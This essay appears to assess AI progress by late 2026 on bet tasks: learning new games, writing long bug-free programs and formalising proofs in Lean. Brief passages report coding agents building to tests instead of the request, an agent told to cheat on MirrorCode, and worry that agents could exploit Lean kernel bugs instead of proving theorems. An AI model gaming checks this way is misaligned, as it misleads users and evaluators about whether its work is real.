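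The Duke harness is more useful as a warning about special-purpose software. Its designers had worked with three of the public games, and on a different one the same model scored 0% with or without it.

Several teams have since reported perfect or nearly perfect scores on the whole public set. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan. When a model scored below 80 on a game, they tried the game again with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with its own agent system. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists another score of 100%, which cost $2,986 for all 25 games.

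These results show that models can play the games with enough help, but not how much of the understanding came from the people who built the software. To make this point, the foundation published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves.

### Pokémon and other commercial games

Commercial games are closer to what most people would mean by "almost any" video game. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed with a vision-only harness, so the model had to play from pictures of the screen. Other Pokémon harnesses give much more help. Some read the player's position and the locations of walls from the game's memory and give the model a map, so it doesn't have to recognise walls or remember where they were.

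Finishing Pokémon FireRed takes a person tens of hours, so a model that finishes it gives good evidence that it can pursue a goal for a long time. This is poor evidence about how the model would handle a new game, because FireRed came out in 2004 and many guides to it are online.

Slay the Spire 2 is a better test, because its makers released it after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, showed the model winning a randomised daily challenge in this card game. It had no guide to that challenge, although its training data presumably included a lot about the first Slay the Spire. The model had also finished the first stages of Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which players change the rules by pushing words around. These stages are easy, so finishing them is weak evidence that the model can solve original puzzles.

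All of these games, like those in ARC-AGI-3, wait for the player to move. A model can think for a minute before playing a card, but in a racing game it has only a fraction of a second to steer.

DeepMind's SIMA agents are the most relevant evidence on real-time games. They watch the screen and use a keyboard and mouse, and DeepMind trained them across many three-dimensional games. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports tests in two environments left out of training, the survival game ASKA and a version of Minecraft called MineDojo. SIMA 2 managed tasks there that the first SIMA struggled with, and its developers concluded that it was approaching the level of a person playing such a game for the first time.

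That comparison covers only the first part of the bet's task. The developers used people's first attempts as the baseline because players learn so fast that they are no longer beginners after two or three tasks. The bet gives AI hours to learn, so the right comparison is with a person who has played for an afternoon. Minecraft is also hardly new to the underlying model, since so many people have written about it online.

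### Which kinds of help would count

The 2024 bet allows developers to tailor a system to a task at modest cost, and the task here is learning new games in general. A harness designed only for games should therefore be acceptable, as long as developers finish it before anyone chooses the games. Notes that the model writes while playing should also be acceptable, as should features such as compaction, which OpenAI already uses in its ordinary products.

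To make a map for one particular game, somebody has to explore that game, or find out where its memory stores the walls, before the AI starts. That person has done some of the learning that the AI is supposed to do for the bet. A tool that builds maps of any game from the screen would avoid this objection. Marcus and Brundage don't discuss such cases, so the judges would have to decide which tools to allow.

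Practice on other games should also be allowed, since human players have usually played something before. This makes the bet more lenient than ARC Prize's official leaderboard, which excludes systems built specially for the benchmark, though they can enter ARC Prize's annual competition. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition for ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, using a system that anyone can download and run offline. The company won a small preview contest in 2025 with 12.58%.

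Cost is not an obstacle for games of this kind. Astra's run with the adapter cost $18,817 for 55 private games, or about $340 per game. That is more than the roughly $13 per attempt that ARC Prize paid people, but well below the bet's suggested limit of $1 million per task.

Time is probably not an obstacle either, at least in games that pause until the player acts. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions instead of minutes, and the only timing result ARC Prize reported was that runs with the adapter were 3.66 times as fast as standard ones. If a model took 30 seconds per action, a game of 300 actions would take two and a half hours, which is within the bet's limit.

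By December 2026, the best systems could learn small turn-based puzzle games at least as well as ordinary people, and probably fast enough for the bet. They could also solve original puzzles in them. The bet's requirement of "almost any" game is harder to meet, because it also covers shooters, racing games and large three-dimensional worlds. The best evidence on those is a year old and shows an agent only approaching a beginner's level. If the judges chose 20 new games from the bestseller lists, a system that could play only games that pause for the player's move would probably fail.

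## Writing long programs without bugs

Both bets require AI to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a specification in ordinary language or through conversations with a non-expert user. Marcus and Brundage also kept a condition from the 2022 offer: "Gluing together code from existing libraries doesn't count." A library is a collection of ready-made code that other programs can use.

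Programmers have used AI heavily for several years, so there is more evidence about this task than about most of the others. But most of that evidence concerns programs that work well enough, while the task requires programs without bugs.

Length is the easiest condition to meet. At 50 lines to a page, 10,000 lines fill 200 pages, which is a fairly small program by professional standards. Length is also a poor measure of difficulty, because a clumsy program can be twice as long as a neat one that does the same job. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic cautioned that a reported eightfold jump in productivity was "almost certainly an overstatement", largely because counting lines of code measures volume rather than quality. Under a literal reading of the bet, a clumsy program of 11,000 lines would qualify but a neat one of 9,000 would not. The judges could avoid this by choosing jobs for which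 a competent programmer would need well over 10,000 lines.

### What "bug-free" can mean

Programmers look for bugs mainly by testing, which means running the program on inputs for which they know the right result. A wrong result reveals a bug, but a right one shows only that the program works for that input. Even a program that adds two whole numbers of 32 binary digits each has about 18 billion billion possible inputs. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take nearly 600 years.

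Testers therefore have to sample. If a program passes 2,000 tests chosen at random from the inputs it will meet in use, they can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.15% of such inputs. A program that handles a million requests a day could still fail about 1,500 times. The bugs that survive testing also tend to involve unusual inputs that nobody thought to try, the kind of rare case that Marcus expects AI to handle badly.

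In formal verification, someone writes a specification in a precise mathematical language and proves that the program meets it for every possible input, which testing can't do. A computer checks the proof, much as it checks proofs in mathematics. But the proof shows only that the program meets the specification. Suppose the specification of a sorting program requires the output to be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and a person has to notice that this requirement is missing.

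The best-known verified program is probably seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers completed their proof in 2009. It had about 8,700 lines of C, so it would have been too short for the bet. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and assumed that the hardware and the compiler (the software that turns C code into machine instructions) worked correctly. A verified program can still fail if such an assumption is false.

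In the bets, the specification is in plain language, so somebody must first decide what it means. A hairdresser who asks for a booking system probably won't think to rule out double bookings, but everyone would call them a bug. It is less clear whether the program should keep the deposit when a customer cancels five minutes beforehand, because that depends on what the hairdresser wanted.

Human programmers wouldn't meet the condition either. If they left only one bug in every 1,000 lines, which would be good work, a 10,000-line program would contain ten bugs on average. If bugs occur independently, the chance that it contains none is about one in 22,000. Programmers would have to average one bug in about 95,000 lines to have a 90% chance of writing the program without any.

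### Reliability and originality

Neither bet sets the number of programs a system must write to count as reliable. As with the proof task, a system that is usually right could easily fail a long series of trials. Who picks the winning attempt also matters. A system may write five versions and keep the one that does best in its own tests, as a careful programmer might. But if a person with access to the judges' tests picks the best of five, the result shows only that the system can succeed sometimes.

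The rule about libraries is harder to interpret. The Manifold question's creator ignored it because he didn't know what Marcus meant, and asked whether Marcus wanted 10,000 lines of assembly, a language close to machine instructions. Nearly all modern programs use libraries, so a complete ban would make the task unlike ordinary programming. A more sensible reading is that library code doesn't count towards the 10,000 lines and mustn't do the main part of the job.

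Besides using libraries, a language model can borrow code by reproducing it from its training data. The bets have no rule about this, but a program reproduced mostly from training data is poor evidence that the model can write a new one.

### Rebuilding existing programs

MirrorCode is the most thorough test of how large a program AI can write by itself. The research group Epoch AI developed it with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It uses 25 existing programs, including tools for biology, cryptography and data compression. For each one, according to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, an AI has to write a program that behaves exactly like the original without seeing its code.

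The AI can run the original program on any input, and it gets the documentation and some of the tests. If the program counts the words in a file, for example, the AI might run it on an empty file, a file of blank spaces and a file that doesn't exist, and record exactly what it prints each time. The AI then writes its own version, runs the tests, fixes what fails and tries again. It has no internet access and can't use outside libraries, which is stricter than most readings of the bet.

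Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and on average the AI never sees 34% of them. If it saw them all, it could store the right answer to each one. To solve the task, the AI's program has to pass every test, matching the original's output exactly. The original program isn't available during scoring, so the AI's version can't secretly run it to get the answers. Epoch AI also instructed an agent to cheat, and it failed.

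The first results came out in April 2026. Rein (2026), in *MirrorCode*, called them evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take weeks. *AI Reimplements 16K LoC Toolkit in Autonomous Weeks-Long Task* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit of about 16,000 lines and more than 40 commands for working with evolutionary trees. Claude Opus 4.7 later did the same in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks.

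The best AI versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing one on an obscure command for changing dates. Epoch AI describes the rebuild as near-perfect. That is probably fair from a user's point of view, but even one known bug is too many for the bet.

Gotree may not satisfy the length condition either. The original program has 16,000 lines, but a rebuild that does the same job can be much shorter.

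By June, at least one run had passed every test on 17 of the 25 programs, and four more programs had a run that scored over 99%. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes these figures from the benchmark's paper. The hardest program was ruff, which checks and formats Python code. AI also struggled with a mathematics package and a library that authenticates email.

Each of those 17 successes required only one model to succeed once, so a single model's average is better evidence of reliability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports the highest average, 56%, for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 averaged 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. These averages include small programs that every model rebuilt reliably,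 so the success rate on long programs was lower.

Accounts differ on how well AI did on the longest programs. The Decoder reported that no model solved any task in the largest category. But the paper, as Clark quotes it, says that Opus 4.7 rebuilt programs larger than gotree, including pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines. The difference may come from the threshold for success, since Epoch AI says that Opus 4.7 "solved" gotree but notes that one test failed.

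Epoch AI's current leaderboard is harder because it drops the small programs and requires each of the other 15 in two languages, usually Go and the much less common Ada. Every model gets three attempts at each task, with up to seven days per attempt. Its score is the average share of perfect results, which is close to what "reliably" means. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since June, so the scores above probably understate what AI could do by December 2026.

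MirrorCode's programs are open source, so their code may well have been in the models' training data. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others they seemed to have memorised. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain most of the results, although it may have helped.

A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter objected that the programs are mostly collections of small standard functions with little architecture, so AI can complete them one easy piece at a time. The objection has some merit, because a program with 40 separate commands is easier to write than one of the same length whose parts all affect each other. But ruff is also largely a long list of separate checks, and it was the program AI did worst on.

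The same reader called access to the original program an "ideal setup". That access is the more serious problem for the bet, because the AI can run the original whenever it needs to check what its own program should do. A new program, such as a booking system for a hairdresser, has no original to check against.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark from the same spring, also asked models to rebuild programs from the working original and its documentation. None of the nine models fully rebuilt any program, and the best passed 95% of the tests on only 3% of tasks. MirrorCode gives the AI a large share of the tests and a very large budget, up to $2,600 and 19 days for one run, which may explain much of the difference in results. The programs and models also differ. Yang and colleagues found that models, unlike human programmers, tended to put everything in one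 big file, a structure that makes later bugs harder to find.

### A compiler written by sixteen agents

In February 2026, Anthropic published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, in which Carlini describes a much longer program, a compiler for the language C written by 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The compiler has 100,000 lines, ten times what the bet requires. It took two weeks and cost just under $20,000, or about 20 cents per line. The agents wrote it in Rust, using only the standard library, and had no internet access.

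Each agent ran in a loop, choosing a new task whenever it finished one. To claim a task, it wrote a small text file so that the others would work on something else. The agents produced 140 million tokens, or 1,400 for each line of the finished compiler. Nearly all of their output was therefore reasoning, commands and code that they later replaced.

The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor and can compile the game Doom. It passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites. Earlier versions of Claude Opus 4 could barely write a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real-world project.

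The compiler still has plenty of faults. It can't compile some projects, and the machine code it produces is slower than that of GCC, a widely used compiler, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. It relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own code for that stage took up more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but couldn't fully fix them, because new features and repairs often broke things that had worked.

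No person wrote the compiler's code, but Carlini helped substantially. He specified parts of the design and put most of his effort into the tests and the other software around the agents. He says the tests have to be nearly perfect, because otherwise Claude "will solve the wrong problem". When the agents began compiling Linux, all 16 got stuck on the same bug and overwrote each other's repairs. To fix this, Carlini had GCC compile most of the files and Claude's compiler the rest. If Linux then failed to run, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and an agent could narrow it down by giving more of them to GCC.

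A non-expert couldn't have done this, and it works only because GCC already exists. As with the programs in MirrorCode, there was a correct program to test the compiler against.

Chris Lattner, who created the compiler system LLVM, reviewed the code. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Lattner as saying it resembles "a competent textbook implementation" of the kind a strong undergraduate team might produce. This is high praise for software that cost $20,000. But compiler textbooks and open-source compilers are common, so the project is better evidence that AI can write very long programs than that it can write original ones.

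### Working from a person's request

A system that works for a non-expert has to find out what the person wants, including things they never mention. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) comes closer to measuring this than the tests on rebuilt programs do. Maintainers of open-source projects set criteria for whether they would accept a change to their code, and a solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. On the previous version, which had smaller tasks and lower standards, the two models scored 54.6% and 53.3%.

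These scores are weighted, so Opus 5.5's 45.5% isn't the share of tasks it completed successfully. The tasks also involve changing existing programs, where a newcomer can easily break an unwritten rule, while the bet allows AI to write a program from scratch. Nevertheless, Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin and so has little reason to exaggerate the problem, says from its own experience that models struggle to infer what users intend and to respect unstated constraints.

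Tests can make the problem worse, because an agent may work towards passing them instead of fulfilling the request. *Building to the Test* (2026) concludes that coding agents "deliver what you check, not what you requested". The researchers asked agents for a library of user-interface components, such as buttons and menus, and checked its behaviour with 222 hidden tests. The tests could run only on a demonstration built with the library, so an agent could perfect the demonstration and neglect the library. The researchers therefore inspected the library separately. In some runs the agents learned the names of the tests they had failed, and in others they got no feedback from the tests.

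The judges of the bet face the same difficulty. If they publish their tests in advance, a system can write a program that passes them but has bugs elsewhere. If they keep the tests secret, they must make sure the tests check only for behavior that the request implies.

Most non-experts would want a program with windows and buttons, but MirrorCode covers only programs that people operate by typing commands. *SWE-Recreation* (2026) extends the approach to graphical applications. The agent is again given a working program instead of a request. It sees only the screen and uses a pointer and keyboard, then has to rebuild the application. The copy must be able to do the complete tasks on a hidden checklist written by people, so one that only looks right will fail. *SWE-Recreation* reported in November 2026 that the ability to rebuild applications this way was still largely untested.

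### Which results would count

The Manifold version of the task is far easier, since it requires only that the AI leave no more bugs than a human would. The question's title also leaves out "reliably". Its author called "bug-free" silly and untestable. If the AI's program has many small bugs and the human's has a few serious ones, he will decide which is better. The AI may ask questions, run tests, submit more than one attempt, and use libraries as often as human programmers do. It only has to handle typical projects, such as a website, at the level of a median programmer at a large technology company. The author explicitly doesn't require highly secure code or an efficient optimising compiler.

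| Result | Length | Known faults | Wording of the bets | Manifold version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gotree, by Claude Opus 4.7 | Original has about 16,000 lines; the rebuild may be shorter | Fails 1 of 2,001 tests | Fails | Probably few enough bugs, but length is uncertain |
| pkl, by Claude Opus 4.7 | Original has 61,000 lines | Sources conflict on whether it passed every test | Unproven | Close, but it had an original to copy |
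| C compiler, by Claude Opus 4.6 | 100,000 lines | Fails about 1% of most test suites; can't compile some projects | Fails | Fails against GCC; may pass against a student team's compiler |

Both versions require starting with only a plain-language request, and none of the three did. None included a comparison with people doing the same job either, so they can't settle the Manifold question. But a person who rewrote gotree in a few weeks would very likely leave more than one bug. If someone ran the comparison with ordinary projects and the models of December 2026, AI would have a good chance of passing.

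Forecasters already expected success well before most of these results came out. Manifold's traders gave their version an 80% chance in July 2025. A few months later, Metaculus forecasters gave a 95% chance that AI would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code before 2030. The Metaculus figure appears beside a related question about when a free and public AI will be able to write working programs of 50,000 lines (LordNPython, 2023). Both forecasts have deadlines at least two years later than Brundage's.

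The chances of the bettor backing AI depend heavily on how the judges read "bug-free". On the strictest reading he can't win this task, because testing can't show that a program has no bugs, and even with a formal proof, people could still dispute whether the specification was right. But the judges could reasonably ask instead for a program in which skilled testers find no bugs within a fixed time.

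They could also measure how good the testers are. Before the testers start, someone else secretly adds 50 bugs to a copy of the program. If the testers find 45 of these, they are catching about 90%. If they also find nine bugs that nobody planted, the program probably had about ten of its own. If they find no unplanned bugs, it probably has very few, although real bugs may be harder to spot than planted ones. Running the same test on programs written by professional teams would show how far the bet's standard exceeds what people achieve.

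At the compiler's price of 20 cents per line, twenty programs of 10,000 lines would cost about $40,000, well within the bet's allowance. Carlini's help would be harder to reproduce, since he spent most of his effort on tests that a non-expert couldn't have written.

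## Translating proofs for a computer and making major discoveries

In both bets, one of the tasks for AI is to turn "arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature" into a form that a computer can check. Mathematicians call this formalisation. The 2024 bet also includes making "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries" with little or no human involvement. The mathematical results of 2026 are relevant to both tasks, because AI systems have often both found a new proof and written a checkable version of it. A few spectacular successes might be enough for the discovery task, but the formalisation task requires a system that can handle whatever proofs the judges choose.

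### How a written proof becomes Lean code

Proofs written for other mathematicians skip the steps readers can fill in. A formal proof contains every step, down to the axioms of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that mathematicians use software to check them. The most popular choice is Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

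To formalise a theorem, someone must define every concept in it, state it in terms of those definitions and prove it in steps that Lean accepts. When the written proof cites an earlier theorem, the formaliser looks for it in a library. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. If the earlier theorem isn't there, the formaliser has to prove it too.

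Lean's homepage has a short example, the theorem that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. A textbook might prove it in two sentences. If the number is prime, it is its own prime factor. If not, it has a smaller factor above 1, and we can repeat the argument with that factor until we reach a prime.

The Lean version begins by defining a prime as a number n that meets this condition:

`1 < n ∧ ∀ k, 1 < k → k < n → ¬ k ∣ n`

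In words, n is greater than 1, and no number k strictly between 1 and n divides it. The theorem is then:

`∀ n, 1 < n → ∃ k, IsPrime k ∧ k ∣ n`

Every number n greater than 1 is divisible by a prime. The proof has two cases. If n is prime, the formaliser needs only the fact that every number divides itself, which is in the library. If n isn't prime, then by definition it has a factor k between 1 and n. Applying the theorem to k gives a prime p that divides k. Another fact from the library then shows that p divides n, since p divides k and k divides n.

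The textbook proof says "until" without showing that the process ends. Applying the theorem to k looks circular, because it uses the theorem to prove itself, and it is legitimate only if the process must end. It must, because k is always smaller than n, and whole numbers above 1 can't keep getting smaller forever. Most readers supply this step without noticing, but Lean won't accept the proof without it.

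Lean has commands that find many small steps of a proof automatically. An AI system can write the larger steps, run Lean, read the error messages and try again until Lean accepts the proof.

### Why the statement matters as much as the proof

As with a verified program and its specification, Lean can check that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means the same as the theorem in the paper. Suppose someone left out the second half of the definition above, so that every number greater than 1 counted as prime. The theorem would then be trivial, because n would be a "prime" factor of n. Lean would accept a proof, and a reader who saw only the theorem's name and that Lean had accepted the proof would be misled.

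Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives another example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Buzzard wrote a three-line version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a statement, but nobody could prove it, so people tend to notice this kind of mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean still accepts the proof.

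In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-written papers containing hundreds of new mathematical results. Buzzard counted 722 papers in November, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, he found about 38 for which the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a judge who checked only whether Lean accepted the code would have counted all of these cases as successes.

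*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) adds that many of the written versions in the release differ from the formal ones in subtle or significant ways.

Checking a formal statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had met nobody who had carefully checked all of them. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable, because most random errors in a definition would make such a theorem false. The proof is weaker evidence against an error that makes the theorem easier to prove.

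This problem did not arise for the Riemann hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, except for some trivial ones. This limits how far the count of primes can differ from its expected value. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib. Experts had therefore vetted the statement before 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude.

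A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem exactly matched Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages had accepted it.

The extra checkers mattered because AI had become good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that every proof must pass. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. He has still written a new checker, with a proof that it can't accept a false proof. This guarantee assumes that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is consistent.

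### What AI has formalised so far

People used to write formal proofs by hand. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to pack spheres, took 20 work-years. The table compares it with some of the largest formal proofs written by AI.

| Theorem or subject | Lines of code | Time | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture, by people | About 500,000 | About 20 work-years | A written proof |
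| Much of a topology textbook, January 2026 | 130,000 | Two weeks | A textbook |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions, March 2026 | 500,000, later cut to 200,000 | – | A published proof |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September 2026 | 13 million | 11 days | A published proof |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | 17 million, later cut to 76,000 | – | No written paper |

AI soon needed much less human help to formalise proofs. In September 2025, the company Math Inc. used AI to formalise the prime number theorem, which describes roughly how common primes are, but people had to step in whenever the AI got stuck. A year later, Anthropic reported that Claude had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem largely by itself. The only human help with the mathematics came from Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, who occasionally gave instructions such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

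Dozens of Claude agents worked on the proof, which uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of each other's work. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and colleagues at Columbia University had designed. It keeps a map of which theorems depend on which, so each agent can see what to prove next. It also stores a plain-language description of every theorem, which lets agents find and reuse earlier work.

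Buzzard checked the result on a machine with 96 cores, where it took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. He had been working on his own formalisation with a five-year grant of £1 million, and in Xena's *FLT* (2026) he wondered whether Anthropic had spent more. The agents produced about six billion tokens, which would have cost less than $1 million at any price below about $167 per million tokens, though the text the agents read would have added to the cost. The bet's suggested budget for the whole task is $1 million, and most papers are far smaller than the literature behind Fermat's Last Theorem.

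Other mathematicians now formalise their own work with AI. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes how he and a collaborator put two of their papers into Lean within a month of starting in February 2026. The code was extremely poor, and the process was far from easy. By November it was much easier, and more than a dozen people in his research community had done the same. Taylor says he was probably the worst student in his Lean course, but about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check that the AI had formalised his papers correctly. The bet's judges should therefore be able to find people who can check the statements.

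Scores on a public benchmark of hard formalisation problems have risen too. The leading system on the Lean leaderboard had solved 45 problems in June 2026, and the leader in September had solved 264. The benchmark supplies each theorem's statement in Lean and systems only have to write the proof, so it doesn't test whether they can translate the statement.

Much of the AI-written code is unpleasant to work with. When Math Inc. formalised the theorem on sphere packing in eight dimensions, a team of mathematicians was already working on the same theorem. Avigad and colleagues write that the team found it easier to throw the AI's code away than to clean it up. This is a serious fault if the aim is a library that people can build on, but it doesn't matter for the bet, which requires only a form suitable for verification.

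### From new proofs to arbitrary ones

Some of the most impressive formalisations are of proofs that AI had just found. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof was formalised in Lean the next day, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

That speed is weaker evidence for the bet than it seems. A system that has just found a proof may still have its reasoning, including steps that a paper would leave out. If one step is hard to formalise, it can look for another route to the same conclusion, and it can favour methods that Mathlib already covers. A system that has to translate somebody else's paper can't count on these advantages. OpenAI also chooses which results to announce, while the judges will choose the papers for the bet.

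*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that Alpöge published a four-page note and the Lean code. The Riemann proof didn't involve translating a paper. Mathematicians are now trying to translate the code into an ordinary proof, which is the reverse of the task in the bet.

Two other results are more relevant. In May 2026, OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Within a week, another company, Logical Intelligence, used its own system to formalise the whole AI-written paper, according to a post by Buzzard quoted on skybrian-links. That system had not found the proof, so it had to work from the paper.

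Fermat's Last Theorem is even better evidence, because people wrote the original proof. Claude followed a 1995 exposition, and Buzzard thinks the formal version faithfully follows the early literature, which runs to thousands of pages. But mathematicians have examined few modern proofs as closely as this one. An ordinary paper may have had only one careful reader, and it may rely on facts that are "known to the experts" but that nobody has written down. A system translating such a paper would have to work out the proofs of those facts itself.

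Some published proofs are also wrong. A system can't formalise a false theorem, so the best it can do is report the error. Marcus and Brundage's test requires success on all 20 papers, but they don't say how to score such a case. The judges could sensibly replace the paper, or give credit if a mathematician confirms the error.

Nobody seems to have published a run of the 20-paper test. Daniel Litt, the mathematician whose objections led to it, has since conceded his own bet against AI in mathematics, as reported in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, but that bet was about writing new papers. The closest thing to a record of formalizing arbitrary papers is perhaps Prove2Me's *Scaling Math Formalization*, which listed 101 completed projects out of 128 in September 2026. Users choose the projects, and the other 27 were still open, so these figures don't give a 79% success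 rate.

A project by Buzzard's team shows roughly what "arbitrary" would require. Xena's *The Annals Challenge* states 50 recent theorems from the Annals of Mathematics, a leading journal, in Lean. They cover about a fifth of the papers the journal has published since 2020. Many of the other papers use concepts that Mathlib doesn't yet define, and the team calls covering nearly all of them a formidable challenge. Adding a few definitions wouldn't solve the problem. In a discussion between Commelin and Buzzard (2026), Buzzard said he had looked for missing definitions in about 250 Annals papers and found none that came up 20 times.

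The 2024 amendment excludes most such papers by keeping the test close to existing libraries, but it doesn't specify which libraries count. If AI-written libraries count, many more papers are eligible, and the judges have more definitions to check.

The judges should also expect the difficulty to vary by field. The "de Bruijn factor" is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the informal one. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, suggests that this factor is very large in that subject, which may be why so few of its theorems were in Lean. A system with a good record in algebra could still fail on a paper from a field where the factor is large.

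In May 2026, before Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, forecasters on Manifold gave an 83% chance to a looser version of the task, formalising 75% of new papers by the end of 2029. By December, AI could probably formalise most of the papers that the amended rule allows, but nobody has shown that it could do 20 in a row, each with a statement faithful to the original.

Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, was among the first to take this possibility seriously, and he and Marcus exchanged views on it in 2022. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, Szegedy (2019) had argued that teaching AI to formalise mathematics might be the best route to general reasoning in mathematics and computer science. Such a system would have to both reason and understand ordinary language, and he expected it to be useful for writing software. According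 to Fortune (2026), he also warned of an AI "supermathematician".

Szegedy's optimism about formalisation has held up better than Marcus's 2022 forecast that AI would not manage it in 2029. The success is weaker evidence of general intelligence in Marcus's sense, because Lean immediately checks whether each step is valid. A system can therefore make thousands of mistakes and still end up with a correct proof. Nothing can check an account of a film character's motives as quickly or with as much certainty.

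### Are the discoveries important enough?

The judges could refuse to count mathematics, because the bet asks for "scientific" discoveries and there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. That would be a narrow reading, since "Nobel-caliber" more naturally describes how important a discovery is, and Marcus and Brundage don't restrict the task to fields that have a Nobel Prize.

By that standard, the best results of 2026 are important enough. The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859 and was perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics. In September, OpenAI showed that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", or become infinite, in finite time when a force acts on the fluid. Both problems are Millennium Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize.

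In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct application for any of the results that OpenAI released in October. One is a very slightly faster method for computing the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing, and he doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. But he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many new things with them, some of practical value.

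The most discussed candidate outside mathematics comes from biology. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that nobody yet knew in early October what the system does.

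The importance of a DNA sequence that looks like CRISPR is impossible to judge when it is first found. It may turn out to be just as useful as CRISPR, or to be a minor variation on something familiar. Biologists had noticed CRISPR's repeating sequences by 1987, but the 2020 Nobel Prize was for the editing method, which came decades later.

### New ways of thinking

The phrase "paradigm-shifting" adds a harder condition. The historian Thomas Kuhn used the term for changes in the basic ideas that scientists in a field work with. Most mathematicians already believe the Riemann hypothesis, so a proof would change few opinions about prime numbers. It could still be paradigm-shifting if its methods changed how mathematicians work on other problems.

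It is too early to tell whether they will. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide that Rubinstein wrote with several AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims whose complete proofs are so far only in Lean. Five days after the original release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the code from 17 million lines to 76,000. That is still about 1,500 printed pages, but people could conceivably read it.

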